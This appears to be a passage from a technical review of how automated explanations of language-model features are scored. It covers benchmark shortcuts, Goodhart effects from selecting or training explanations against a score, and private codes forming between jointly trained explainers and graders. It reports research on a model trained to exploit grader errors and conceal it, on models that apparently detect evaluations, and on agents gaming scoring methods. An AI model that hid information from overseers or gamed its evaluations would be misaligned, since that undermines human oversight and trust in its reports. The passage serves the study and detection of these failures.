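| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | Number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
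| Delphi, default settings | "No" if one fixed position has a mark | 0.978 | – |

The Gemma items are longer, and the strongest activation can fall anywhere in the text, so the centre rule scores 0.552, little better than guessing. Delphi no longer centres its texts by default, but it always marks the same position in inactive ones. Chen also found that ten of the 50 activating texts in Delphi's test set for each feature had already been shown to the explainer. SAEBench centres its texts but shows them without marks, so rules about marks can't be applied to them.

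These results do not show that the graders used the shortcuts. A grader that fully used the centre mark would have scored about 0.98. For the first 50 features, Chen looked at the few items where the centre rule gives the wrong answer. Each of three graders accepted nine or ten of the 11 activating texts without a centre mark and rejected all five inactive texts with one. This gives no sign that they followed the centre mark, though 16 items per grader are too few to rule it out. It remains unclear whether graders used the number of marks, since they did somewhat better on features where that rule worked better.

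### The right text or the right token

Simulation scores also have a shortcut. On a top-and-random test, a simulator can raise its score considerably by recognising which texts activate the unit, even if it cannot identify which tokens do.

A unit might have activations of 0, 8, 0, 0 on one four-token text and zero throughout another. A simulator that predicts 1 for every token of the first text and 0 for every token of the second would have a correlation of 0.38 with the true activations, although its predictions don't show which token activated the unit.

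Chen uses a standard decomposition to separate the two kinds of success. Let $\eta^2$ be the share of the variance in true activations that comes from differences between the texts' averages, and $\hat\eta^2$ the same share for the predictions. Let $r_b$ be the correlation between the true and predicted averages of the texts. Let $r_w$ be the correlation that remains after subtracting each text's average from its tokens. Then the simulation score is

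$$r = \underbrace{r_w\sqrt{1-\eta^2}\,\sqrt{1-\hat\eta^2}}_{\text{within texts}} + \underbrace{r_b\,\eta\,\hat\eta}_{\text{between texts}}$$

In the example, every token of a text gets the same prediction, so the within-text part is zero. The predicted averages match the true ones apart from scale, so $r_b$ and $\hat\eta$ are both 1 and the score is $\eta = \sqrt{8/56} \approx 0.38$. No simulator that makes the same prediction for every token of a text can score higher than $\eta$.

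On Chen's 400 neurons from GPT-2 XL, $\eta$ averages 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations. To reach 0.288, a predictor would need each text's true average activation, which a simulator does not have. But OpenAI's files list the five most strongly activating texts first, and a rule that predicts activation only on those five scores 0.227. A predictor that cannot tell which tokens in a text activate the neuron can therefore score 0.2 on this kind of test. Chen chose the first-five rule after looking at the data, and GPT-4 never saw the order of the texts.

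Jev, the commercial model, outscored GPT-4 on these neurons by 0.037. The decomposition attributes 0.027 of this lead to differences between texts and only 0.010 to differences within them, so Jev was mainly better at identifying which texts activate a neuron.

### Shuffled explanations and cleaner texts

A direct test of whether a grader uses the explanation is to give it another unit's explanation and score it again on the same items. If the grader depends only on a shortcut, its score should stay the same. On the 400 neurons, this shuffled-explanation control lowered Jev's average from 0.197 to 0.017.

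Chen also built test items without the centring. For each of 49 GPT-2 small features, he cut 64-token passages from ordinary web text, usually five that activated the feature and five random ones, and varied the position of the activation. Always predicting activation at one position now scored at most 0.015, even with the best position chosen afterwards. Jev scored 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Of the 0.331, 0.285 came from within texts, so on these items Jev mostly succeeded by finding the right tokens. The open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.194 with real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

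A further experiment by Chen shows a weakness in the shuffled control. He trained a small network on Neuronpedia's centred texts to predict activations from an explanation and a text. It scored 0.526 on new features and kept only 31% of that score when the explanations were shuffled, which suggests that most of the score came from the explanations. But the same network trained without explanations scored 0.438, 83% of the original score. A wrong explanation can mislead a grader, so the drop after shuffling may overstate how much the right explanation helped. On the passages without centring, the score of the network trained with explanations fell to 0.193.

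### Whether the shortcut changes the conclusions

Shortcuts can raise all scores without changing how the features rank. Chen tested for a change in ranking with a preregistered analysis. He compared Jev's simulation scores for the 49 features on Neuronpedia's centred texts with Jev's scores on the cleaner passages and with the scores of a rule that always predicts activation at the centre. He decided beforehand that he would conclude the shortcut distorted the ranking if the scores on centred texts agreed clearly better with the rule's scores than with those on the cleaner passages.

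The rank correlation was lower with the rule (0.51) than with the cleaner passages (0.73). The shortcut has some effect on the scores, but the test did not show that it changes how the features rank. The test would have missed a moderate effect, because on Chen's artificial data it detected harm only once the shortcut had a weight of 0.6 in the scores. Chen also used only one grader and one autoencoder.

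Jev averaged 0.478 on the centred texts and 0.331 on the cleaner passages, where 44 of the 49 features scored lower. Centring may be one reason for the difference, but the cleaner passages are also longer and include a larger share of inactive texts. Comparing scores across the two sets would therefore be misleading.

Chen also tested whether the shortcut affects the choice between explanations of the same feature. Neuronpedia has two or more explanations for each of the 49 features. For 36 features, the same explanation scored highest on both the centred texts and the cleaner passages. The other 13 (27%) are weak evidence against the centred texts, because two random halves of a single set also gave different top explanations for 25% to 31% of the features. With so few texts, an explanation will sometimes score higher than another by chance.

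### What to report

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* recommends a stability check before anyone uses scores to compare autoencoders. Researchers should repeat the scoring on several random draws, then compute the ICC and the overlap between the top lists. An ICC below 0.5, or an overlap less than twice the chance level, is a reason for caution. Passing both is a minimum requirement and does not show that the score measures the right thing. The paper also asks researchers to report:

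- the corpus, with its size and type of text;
- the number of activating texts and how they were selected;
- the number of independent draws;
- the name and version of the explainer;
- at least one measure of stability.

The list omits the grader, although scores for the same explanations can differ considerably between graders, as Chen's comparison of simulators showed.

Chen mainly recommends reporting each score alongside the best score that a rule can reach on the same items without the explanation. He counts a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats that rule's score and falls to that level or below when the explanations are shuffled. For simulation, he also recommends reporting the within-text part of the score separately.

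Chen also recommends starting texts at random distances from the activation and giving the subject model its usual start-of-text token when computing activations. Without that token, the activations he computed for GPT-2 small had a median correlation of 0.08 with Neuronpedia's, compared with 0.98 when he included it. For fuzzing, he recommends marking inactive texts in the same pattern as activating texts, for example by copying the marked positions from a randomly chosen activating text of the same length. He proved that any rule based only on the marks would then have an expected balanced accuracy of 0.5, but he did not build such items or test graders on them.

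## Choosing and training explanations to raise the score

A noisy score does little harm when researchers only read it. It does more harm when they use it to choose explanations, because some of the chosen explanations will have scored well due to noise. The harm grows as researchers optimise the score harder. They can revise a single explanation after seeing where it fails, have an agent revise it many times, keep the best of many candidates, or train the explainer until it normally produces high-scoring explanations.

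### Revising an explanation against counterexamples

In 2023, Bills and colleagues tried revising explanations. GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples to an explanation, the team ran them through the subject model, and GPT-4 rewrote the explanation using the resulting activations. OpenAI reported that this raised scores. For the "stop" feature, GPT-4 might generate a sentence about a bus stop and, after the feature stays inactive on it, narrow the explanation to "stop" after "don't" or "won't".

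This optimises the score only weakly, because GPT-4 revises the explanation in response to activations, not the grade. It also adds information the explainer lacked, since the original prompt shows mainly texts that activate the unit. An explanation can improve more than its score does. For example, "stop" already scores about 1 on the ten-text test, so the corrected version has almost no room to score higher.

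In later work, Ma and colleagues look for harder counterexamples, using close negative sentences to expose broad explanations. Their method also refines explanations over several steps, following a tree of alternatives. They write each explanation as a set of components, which suits features with more than one meaning.

Revision is riskier when the only feedback is the grade. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which one model looked for defects and a second judged its reasons. One change to the first model's prompt raised the share of reasons that passed from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not improve.

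### Agents that test hypotheses

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, automated the whole cycle of testing and revision with GPT-5 agents. The agents read the ten texts that activate a feature most strongly and write four hypotheses. For each one, they write a text that should activate the feature and measure the activation. They then accept the hypothesis, reject it, refine it, or keep it and try another text. Once they have accepted or rejected every hypothesis, or run out of turns, they combine the accepted ones into an explanation.

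An explanation on Neuronpedia linked one feature of the model Qwen3-4B to English contractions with "n't". The agents tried "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the explanation to the ending of "can't". For a feature about locks in computer code, they checked that a sentence about locking a door did not activate it. A handful of random texts would be unlikely to cover either case.

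Han and colleagues used two measures. Generative accuracy is the share of newly written texts that activate the feature above half its highest activation in the original ten texts. Predictive accuracy is a simulation score on stored texts that the agents had not seen. The results were averaged over 12 layers in three models, with only ten features per layer. Generative accuracy was 0.59, compared with 0.30 for Neuronpedia's method, which also used GPT-5. Predictive accuracy was 0.71, compared with 0.64.

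The larger gain came on the measure that most resembles the agents' own test, in which they write a text and check whether it activates the feature. Some of that gain may come from fitting explanations to the test, but some is surely real, since explanations such as the one about "n't" were too broad. The predictive gain is better evidence because the agents did not optimise it directly, but it is much smaller.

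Neither measure accounts for readability. One of the final explanations begins "m-final subword detector (case-/domain-agnostic) with vowel+m hierarchy". A grader may be able to apply this, but most people would struggle to.

Parkhamchuk and Payne gave their agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a tool that scored its explanations. The agent could also write texts designed to disprove its hypothesis, and it could amplify a feature to see the effect on the studied model's output. On one feature, it ran five rounds of hypothesis tests, then rephrased its explanation 45 times for a 2% gain without investigating further. It rarely amplified features, even though about 15% of the features the researchers examined were best explained by their effects on the output. Knowing these effects did not raise detection or fuzzing scores.

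As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised the agent's instructions, its explanations came to resemble those of Delphi, the standard software. The agent averaged 81.6% across detection, fuzzing and embedding scores, compared with 83.8% for Delphi. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring result scored higher than both. The researchers concluded that all their approaches had drifted towards "gaming the scoring method".

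Explanations that human experts had written with care got the lowest detection scores in their comparison, averaging 58.0%. For one feature, Delphi's explanation was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5%. The experts' explanation, which scored 59%, was that the feature activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". Any text containing "so far" fits both explanations, so a grader that applied them correctly should have accepted nearly all the activating texts with either one. Most of the 38-point difference is therefore probably due to the grader misapplying the longer explanation. The comparison covers only 27 features, and no independent raters judged which explanations were better, so some of the experts' explanations may have deserved their low scores.

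### The arithmetic of selection

A researcher can raise the score without an agent by having the explainer write $k$ explanations of the same unit, having the grader score them all, and keeping the one with the highest score. The more error the scores contain, the less that explanation's higher score reflects a real improvement.

Suppose a candidate's score is $S = Q + E$, where $Q$ is its quality and $E$ an independent error. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so $S$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. Let $c_k$ be the average of the highest of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.965 for $k = 25$. The winner's expected score and quality are

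$$\mathbb{E}[S_{\text{best}}] = \sqrt{2}\,c_k \approx 2.78 \qquad \mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{best}}] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[S_{\text{best}}] \approx 1.39$$

This is the regressional effect: half of the apparent gain is error.

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Quality if chosen without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 1.16 |
| 25 | 2.78 | 1.39 | 1.97 |
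| 50 | 3.18 | 1.59 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |

Selection still works well here, because an explanation 1.39 standard deviations above average is better than about 92% of candidates. But the 2.78 overstates how good the explanation is.

A noisier test raises the winner's expected score but lowers its expected quality. If the error has a variance of 9 instead of 1, the highest-scoring of 25 explanations has an expected score of 6.21 and an expected quality of 0.62. Someone who sees only the winning scores could easily prefer the noisier test.

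Rescoring the winner removes only the part of the error that changes between tests. If half of the error variance comes from the particular texts and half from the grader's lasting preferences, such as a liking for certain phrasings, the winner's score of 2.78 falls to about 2.08 when the same grader scores it on new texts. It falls to 1.39, the true quality, only when a second grader with unrelated preferences scores it on new texts. A small drop on new texts therefore shows that the texts added little noise, but the grader could still be wrong.

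### Heavier tails and shared errors

The normal distribution is a kind assumption because extreme errors are so rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what happens when a researcher accepts only candidates whose score exceeds a threshold $t$, and then raises the threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has light enough tails, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit. If the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than that of quality, then

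$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[Q \mid Q+E \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[Q]$$

The accepted candidates' scores keep rising, but their quality ends up no better than average, because a very high score almost always comes from one enormous error unrelated to quality.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* also describes an intermediate case. If quality has a limit and the errors follow an exponential distribution, quality rises at first and then levels off while the score keeps rising. For heavy-tailed errors, the paper gives a rough rule that one can safely select no fewer than the top $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ of candidates, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the score and the goal. With a correlation of 0.9, that is the top 49%. Picking the best of 25, or the top 4%, would require a correlation of 0.9992, and no explanation score agrees with human judgement nearly that well.

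A score with a maximum has no heavy tail in the strict sense, but a small group of bad candidates near the maximum has much the same effect. Suppose 4% of an explainer's candidates are too broad but outscore every accurate one, because the test doesn't detect the problem. Choosing the best of more candidates then raises the score, but it also raises the chance of choosing a bad explanation, from 4% with one candidate to 18% with 5, 64% with 25 and 87% with 50.

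Selection can also fail with light tails if the size of the error depends on quality. In an example based on one from Kwa and colleagues, quality is standard normal, and the grader is exact except for candidates within one point of average. For these, its errors average zero but have a standard deviation of 2. A score of 6 could come from a candidate with a quality of 6, six standard deviations above average, but it is far more likely to come from one with a quality of 1 and an error of 5. However strictly the researcher selects, the expected quality stays below about 1.

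Errors shared by all candidates, such as those from an unlucky sample of texts, are harmless because, as Wahi points out, they don't change the ranking. If half of the error variance in the first example is shared by all candidates, the winner's expected quality rises from 1.39 to 1.60. Scores too unstable to rank features may therefore still be good enough to choose between explanations of one feature, provided all the explanations are scored on the same texts.

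### The best of 25 explanations

In the largest test of this approach, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research group Transluce explained all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about $0.046 per neuron. To make scoring cheap, they fine-tuned a copy of the same model to predict each token's activation from an explanation. The test set for each neuron had 20 texts with the strongest activations and five random ones, and the score was the usual pooled correlation.

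Choosing among candidate explanations can greatly change a single neuron's score. One neuron activates on fragments such as "ab" in "stab" and "LAB". Of five candidate explanations, four were about things like technical terms or capital letters and scored between 0.01 and 0.28. The fifth named the fragments and scored 0.86, a difference too large for noise to plausibly explain.

On average, the best score rose with the number of candidates along a power law that levelled off. A curve fitted to results for up to 25 candidates accurately predicted the results for 26 to 50. Such a curve helps in deciding how many candidates to generate, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from better explanations. In the arithmetic above, the curve for the winner's score has the same shape, though not necessarily the same scale, whatever share of the score is error.

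Choi and colleagues also found that asking the explainer to reason step by step lowered the best scores. They suspect that it made the candidates less varied. The best score among $k$ candidates depends on both the average and the spread of their scores, so an explainer with a lower average but more varied scores can still produce the highest-scoring explanation. With 25 candidates, increasing the standard deviation by 0.05 makes up for a drop of 0.1 in the average.

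The team then fine-tuned the explainer, GPT-4o mini, on the highest-scoring of 50 explanations for each of 2,000 neurons. The best of 50 candidates from the fine-tuned explainer scored as well as the best of about 150 from the original. Each published explanation is the best of 25 from the fine-tuned version. However, fine-tuning also teaches the explainer any phrasing that scored well only because of a bias in the simulator.

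### What "better than human" means here

On 100 neurons, the selected explanations scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for those of a human expert. For both the explainer and the human, the team used a simulator to find each neuron's highest-scoring explanation on a validation set, then used the same simulator to score that explanation on a separate set of test texts.

The best-of-25 explanations scored only 0.04 lower on the test set than on the validation set, so luck with the texts accounts for little. Using separate texts does not remove any consistent bias the simulator has toward certain explanations. Choi and colleagues had also trained the simulator on explanations from a similar explainer, including some that an earlier version of the simulator had scored highest. This could have made it better at applying explanations in this explainer's phrasing than in a person's.

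They therefore rescored everything with a second grader that had played no part in the selection, Llama-3.1-70B with an ordinary simulation prompt. The selected explanations averaged 0.38 and the human ones 0.34. The lead shrank from 0.06 to 0.04, but scores were lower overall, so the proportional lead stayed at about 11%. The result is less certain with the second grader (p = 0.02) and holds for 65 of 100 neurons, compared with 75 for the first. Still, this is good evidence that the lead was not just a quirk of the simulator used to select the explanations.

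One researcher wrote all the human explanations in the comparison. The team chose this person from four experts who had written explanations for a few neurons, because their explanations consistently scored highest. The researcher could see the simulator's scores on the validation set and revise accordingly, so the human explanations were also optimised for the score, but with about three attempts per neuron compared with the explainer's 25.

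The number of attempts alone could produce a lead of this size. The best of 25 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.12 standard deviations higher than the best of three. If the expert and the explainer were equally good, and the scores of their explanations for a given neuron had a standard deviation of 0.05, the explainer would lead by 0.056 on average. This is only a rough guide, because the expert was revising rather than drawing at random.

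People also may not prefer the explanation with the higher score. For one neuron, the explainer wrote that it responds to technical terms related to reinforcement learning and gave three examples. The expert wrote the same thing without the word "technical" and gave seven. The explainer's version scored 0.83 and the expert's 0.74, a larger gap than the average lead, yet most readers would call them the same explanation.

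"Better than human" therefore means that the best of 25 automated attempts predicted a neuron's activations more accurately than the best of about three attempts by one expert. Two language models did the scoring, mostly on the texts that activated the neuron most strongly. Nobody asked people which explanations they found clearer or more useful. Choi and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may lead a simulator to give higher scores to explanations that people find less interpretable. They also found that precision mattered when they used the explanations to steer the model, but a test with only five random texts can hardly measure precision.

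*NeuronScope* repeats the selection for up to five rounds. In each round, GPT-4o uses the previous explanations and their scores to write eight new candidates, and a fine-tuned simulator picks the best. Scores rose by about 0.05 to 0.10 and then levelled off. The study measures this gain with the same kind of score it uses for selection, and does not report a check with a second grader. With up to 40 candidates, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.04 would raise the highest score by about 0.09 even if no candidate were better than the first.

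### Training the explainer on activations

Selection can only choose among explanations that the explainer has already written. Picking the best of 25 makes any given explanation at most 25 times as likely. If the explainer writes a certain misleading phrase once in a million attempts, selection raises that to at most one in 40,000, whereas training could make it routine. Wahi cautions that the damage doesn't depend only on how far a method can move the explainer from its usual output, because a flaw may be so close to that output that even mild selection will pick it.

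Explainers can also be trained without using the score. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained explainers to reproduce existing explanations of features in Llama-3.1-8B. On features held out from training, some explainers produced explanations with higher simulation scores than the existing ones, which averaged 0.43. An explainer that learns from many imperfect examples can apparently avoid some of their individual mistakes.

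*SAEExplainer* starts the same way, by imitating explanations from Neuronpedia, and then trains on activations. The explainer sees no example texts. It receives the feature's direction, added to its own internal activations, and puts it into words. For each feature it writes six candidate explanations. Another model writes four short texts $t$ to fit each candidate $e$, and the candidate's score is the highest activation $a_t$ that any of them produces:

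$$s(e) = \max_{t \in \{t_1,\dots,t_4\}} a_t$$

The highest-scoring candidate becomes the preferred explanation. The rejected explanation is normally the best candidate scoring at least 15% lower, so that the contrast is not too easy. Direct preference optimisation then adjusts the explainer to make the preferred explanation more likely relative to the rejected one. The adjusted explainer writes new candidates, and the process repeats.

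This reward counts only the best text, so an explanation whose four texts produce activations of 100, 0, 0 and 0 beats one whose texts all produce 60. The reward does not penalise an explanation for leaving out other inputs that activate the feature, which is why generative scores tend to favour narrow explanations. Activations also have no fixed ceiling, so the warning about heavy tails applies more directly here than to a correlation.

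The table shows results, as percentages, for 300 new features in layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Generative accuracy is the share of ten new texts that activate the feature to at least half its highest recorded activation. The input and output scores come from the two tests by Gur-Arieh and colleagues.

| Explanations by | Generative accuracy | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default method | 27.8 | 70.3 | 57.3 |
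| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.4 | 86.3 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5 | 49.3 | 86.3 | 64.0 |
| SAEExplainer | 54.5 | 84.3 | 72.3 |

SAEExplainer improved most over its original teacher, Neuronpedia, on the measure closest to its training reward. It scored 5 points higher than Claude on generative accuracy and 2 points lower on the input score. With 300 features, a 2-point difference could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that training harmed anything. Across the six layers tested in three models, SAEExplainer had the highest generative accuracy on all six, and the highest input and output scores on five each.

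The output scores are the more surprising result, since the reward never involved the model's output. Training may have produced explanations that capture more of what a feature does. A simpler possibility is that the explanations name more specific words, which the judge in this test can spot more easily.

### The Dart explanation

The explanation about the Dart programming language shows what this kind of training encourages. It is 30 words long and names a library, a file, a class and two programming concepts. The text written to fit it packs all of these into a single sentence. The feature's activation on that text reached 135.5, compared with the highest activation Neuronpedia had on record, 80.6.

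*SAEExplainer* treats the higher figure as confirmation that the method goes beyond the limits of existing explanations. The figure shows that the explanation contains something that strongly activates the feature. But an explanation can exceed the previous maximum without being more accurate, because programmers seldom use five such terms in one sentence. If several terms each add to the activation, a longer list produces a higher maximum, and the reward encourages the explainer to write lists. Testing each term separately would show which ones matter.

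The film-title feature follows the same pattern. The text for the "Hates" explanation lists three invented titles that each contain the word, and it reaches 12.4, more than four times the recorded maximum of 3.0.

The study also varied how many candidates the explainer wrote when building its training examples. Each increase, from two to six to ten, raised generative accuracy and lowered the output score. The researchers call this a fundamental trade-off, in which optimising for the highest activation reduces "broad semantic fidelity". Goodhart's law would predict this, but the evidence is limited to three settings on one layer. In a separate check on another layer, changing only the random seed produced output scores with a standard deviation of 1.8 points.

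### Whether people can use the trained explanations

The best evidence that training did more than exploit the reward comes from a test with human annotators. Three annotators each received explanations of 50 features without knowing which method had produced them. For each feature, they saw two texts with similar meanings and had to pick the one that strongly activated the feature. The other did not activate it at all. Guessing would give 25 correct answers out of 50 on average.

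On average, the annotators were right on 43.7 of 50 features with SAEExplainer's explanations, 40.7 with Claude's, 37.3 with GPT-5's and 31.0 with Neuronpedia's default ones. The improvement over Neuronpedia is too large to be due to chance, but with about 150 judgements per method, the three-feature lead over Claude could well be due to chance.

The narrow wording seems to help here because the annotators had to separate texts on similar topics. Narrow wording also helps to tell features apart. In a sample of 2,000 Llama features, the study counted how often pairs that pointed in very different directions still had explanations that were among the most similar. This happened for 15.9% of such pairs with Neuronpedia's explanations, 6.7% with Claude's and 3.7% with SAEExplainer's.

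The annotators saw only strong activations, so an explanation that covered only a feature's strongest inputs would still have done well. Repeating the task with weakly activating texts would test what the reward doesn't measure. Human checks will matter more as explainers improve, since a capable explainer might try to mislead its grader.

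## When the explainer and its grader are trained together

Bills and colleagues checked for steganography, in which a text gives a grader information that human readers do not get from it. This can arise without any intent to mislead. Suppose an explainer writes "kitchen utensils" for every unit that responds to days of the week, and the grader has learned to predict activations on "Monday" and "Friday" from that phrase. The explanation would score highly, but anyone who read it would be wrong about the unit.

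Nobody trained GPT-4 on the simulation score, so there was little pressure towards a private code between explainer and grader. Training an explainer against a fixed grader adds pressure, but the explainer can only exploit phrases that the grader already misreads. Joint training removes that limit. If the explainer happens to write "kitchen utensils" slightly more often for day-of-the-week units, the grader improves by learning the association, and the explainer then earns a higher reward for the phrase. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, compares this to the philosopher David Lewis's signalling games, in which a sender and a receiver share a reward when the receiver responds correctly. A signal means whatever the two have settled on, and the reward does not depend on whether that meaning matches ordinary English.

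### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that trains an explainer and a grader together. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two modified copies of the subject model. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector, which is the full list of numbers in the residual stream at one layer and one token. It describes the vector in up to about 500 tokens of text. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. If $h$ is the vector, $z$ the description and $\hat h(z)$ the reconstruction, the verbaliser's reward is

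$$r(h,z) = -\lVert h - \hat h(z) \rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to reduce the same error. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where $\bar h$ is the average vector:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

An FVE of 1 is perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

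These descriptions cover a model's whole state at one token, so a reconstructor predicts thousands of numbers for that token. A neuron explanation instead covers what one neuron responds to across many texts, and a simulator uses it to predict one number at each of many tokens. Both methods use a model's success at recovering activations from a written description as a proxy for whether the description is true and understandable, so a high score can mislead in similar ways.

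Two measures keep the descriptions in readable English. Before the joint training, the researchers fine-tune both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each token. This alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The joint training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, while a penalty keeps the verbaliser's output close to what it was after fine-tuning. In early experiments without the fine-tuning, some runs ended in garbled text while the FVE still rose.

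### What the descriptions reveal

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions on five tasks with known answers, such as inferring a user's occupation. Results improved during training for all three Claude models they studied, although some gains were small. On a classification task, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

Stronger evidence comes from auditing. The researchers tested the autoencoder on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that others had trained to exploit known errors in the models that grade its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Auditing agents with access to the autoencoder could identify this motive without seeing any of the training data, but sparse autoencoders did not reliably help them. In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which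 led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

Editing a description can also change the model's behaviour. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers replaced the rabbit-related words in the description with mouse-related ones. They reconstructed a vector from each version and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

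The researchers found little sign of a private code in the descriptions. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. But the researchers warn that the objective does not require a description to be readable or related in meaning to the vector, and they think enough optimisation would probably produce steganography.

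The team also found many false claims in the descriptions. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims were more often correct when they concerned general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several tokens rather than appearing once. The team therefore reads the descriptions for themes and confirms important findings by other methods.

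Claims about what the model believes are harder to check. The descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations suggested that the model suspected a test more often during safety evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that an internal state that tracked artificial wording or benchmark formatting would change in the same way. More generally, they argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify a vector, which it could do without describing what the vector represents.

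### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested whether reconstruction depends on the individual claims in a description. For each claim $c$, a language model rewrites the description $z$ so that this claim alone becomes false, giving $z_{\neg c}$. If $\tilde r$ is the reconstruction score, scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the claim's effect is

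$$\Delta\tilde r(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c})$$

Dingeto calls a claim grounded if the drop exceeds a threshold.

On a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, the descriptions scored 0.84 on average, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, and 4% at a threshold of 0.02. Paraphrasing a description preserved 89% of its score, while masking its content words left 4%. The score therefore seems to depend on the general subject of the text and hardly at all on the specific facts. Many of those facts may not be in the vector, since linear classifiers (probes) could rarely recover them.

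The 2% is a lower bound. In a related check, reconstruction picked out a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the test detected grounded claims at the same rate, the true share of grounded claims would be about 8%, which is still low.

Dingeto then tried to train the verbaliser to make grounded claims. The reward rose, but the share of grounded claims in a separate test did not. The verbaliser had merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted. Using an outside judge of truth to choose the best of five descriptions lowered the share of false claims only slightly, from 75% to 69%.

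Denamganaï found a similar weakness in one released autoencoder by using its reconstructor to choose between descriptions. The reconstructor chose a vector's own description over one from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a copy with one claim made false, it chose the original only 60% of the time, with a standard error of 7 percentage points, which is not clearly better than chance. The verbaliser wrote the original descriptions, and some of their claims may already have been false, which would make the second task harder than it looks.

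### Private codes in made-up stories

Dingeto also built a setting in which every claim has a known answer. Small transformers learned from 120,000 stories, each generated from a template with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The verbaliser received an activation from a point after the first three details and before the last two. In one case it produced the following description, which had a score of 0.94:

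| Detail | In the story | In the description | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The score depends on three false details and hardly at all on the only correct one. "Paint" affects it most, although the model had not yet reached the activity and so had no information about it. The word can still help the reconstructor if the verbaliser tends to use it for a particular kind of vector.

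To check whether such words belonged to a private code, Dingeto trained a second reconstructor without using the pair's output. With this reconstructor, the share of grounded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23 for the details that carried codes. True claims that had been grounded remained so, which suggests that the second reconstructor was not simply worse. It lowered the overall score by 0.17 to 0.38. Codes appeared in all five runs with standard training.

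The released autoencoders seem different. Denamganaï had an unrelated model reword the descriptions, which moved the reconstruction only 2% of the way towards that of another activation. The made-up stories may make codes more likely because each detail has only 6 to 20 possible values, so a changed word is an easy signal to learn. But Dingeto found a similar pattern in an autoencoder for the pretrained model Pythia-160M, where 48% of the words the verbaliser named were grounded and only 6% were true.

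An independent grader can reveal a code that only the explainer and its original grader share, but it may still give a high score to a description that gets the theme right and invents the details. The Qwen descriptions kept most of their score when paraphrased, yet few of their specific claims were grounded. Researchers therefore need to check individual claims as well as use an independent grader.

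### Training the subject model instead

Dingeto's remedy, called RECAP, changes the subject model so that chosen information is easy to read from its activations. During training, simple linear predictors try to recover that information from a layer, and their error counts towards the model's own:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{predictors}}$$

Here $w$ sets how much weight the predictors get. They learn from external facts, such as which words occurred in the text. They take the activations directly as input, so there is no intermediate text in which a code could form.

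In the story models, new verbalisers then stated the chosen details correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared. The results on Pythia-160M were weaker. With 64 chosen words, about 44% of the words the verbaliser named were true, compared with 6% without RECAP. False words that the reconstruction depended on became less common but did not disappear.

Auditors can check a description against a probe, which may be the more useful result. In one test, an adversary replaced true words in the descriptions with false ones, choosing the replacements that kept the reconstruction score highest. This avoided about 87% of the score penalty for a random false word. A newly trained probe still distinguished true words from false ones with an AUROC of 0.95 on the RECAP model, compared with 0.51 on the ordinary one.

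This protection covers only the chosen words. The RECAP model had no advantage on other words, so an auditor who does not know in advance what to look for gains little. Most of the benefit also disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the predictors. A probe shows what information an activation contains, which may differ from the information the model uses.

### More informative and less reliable

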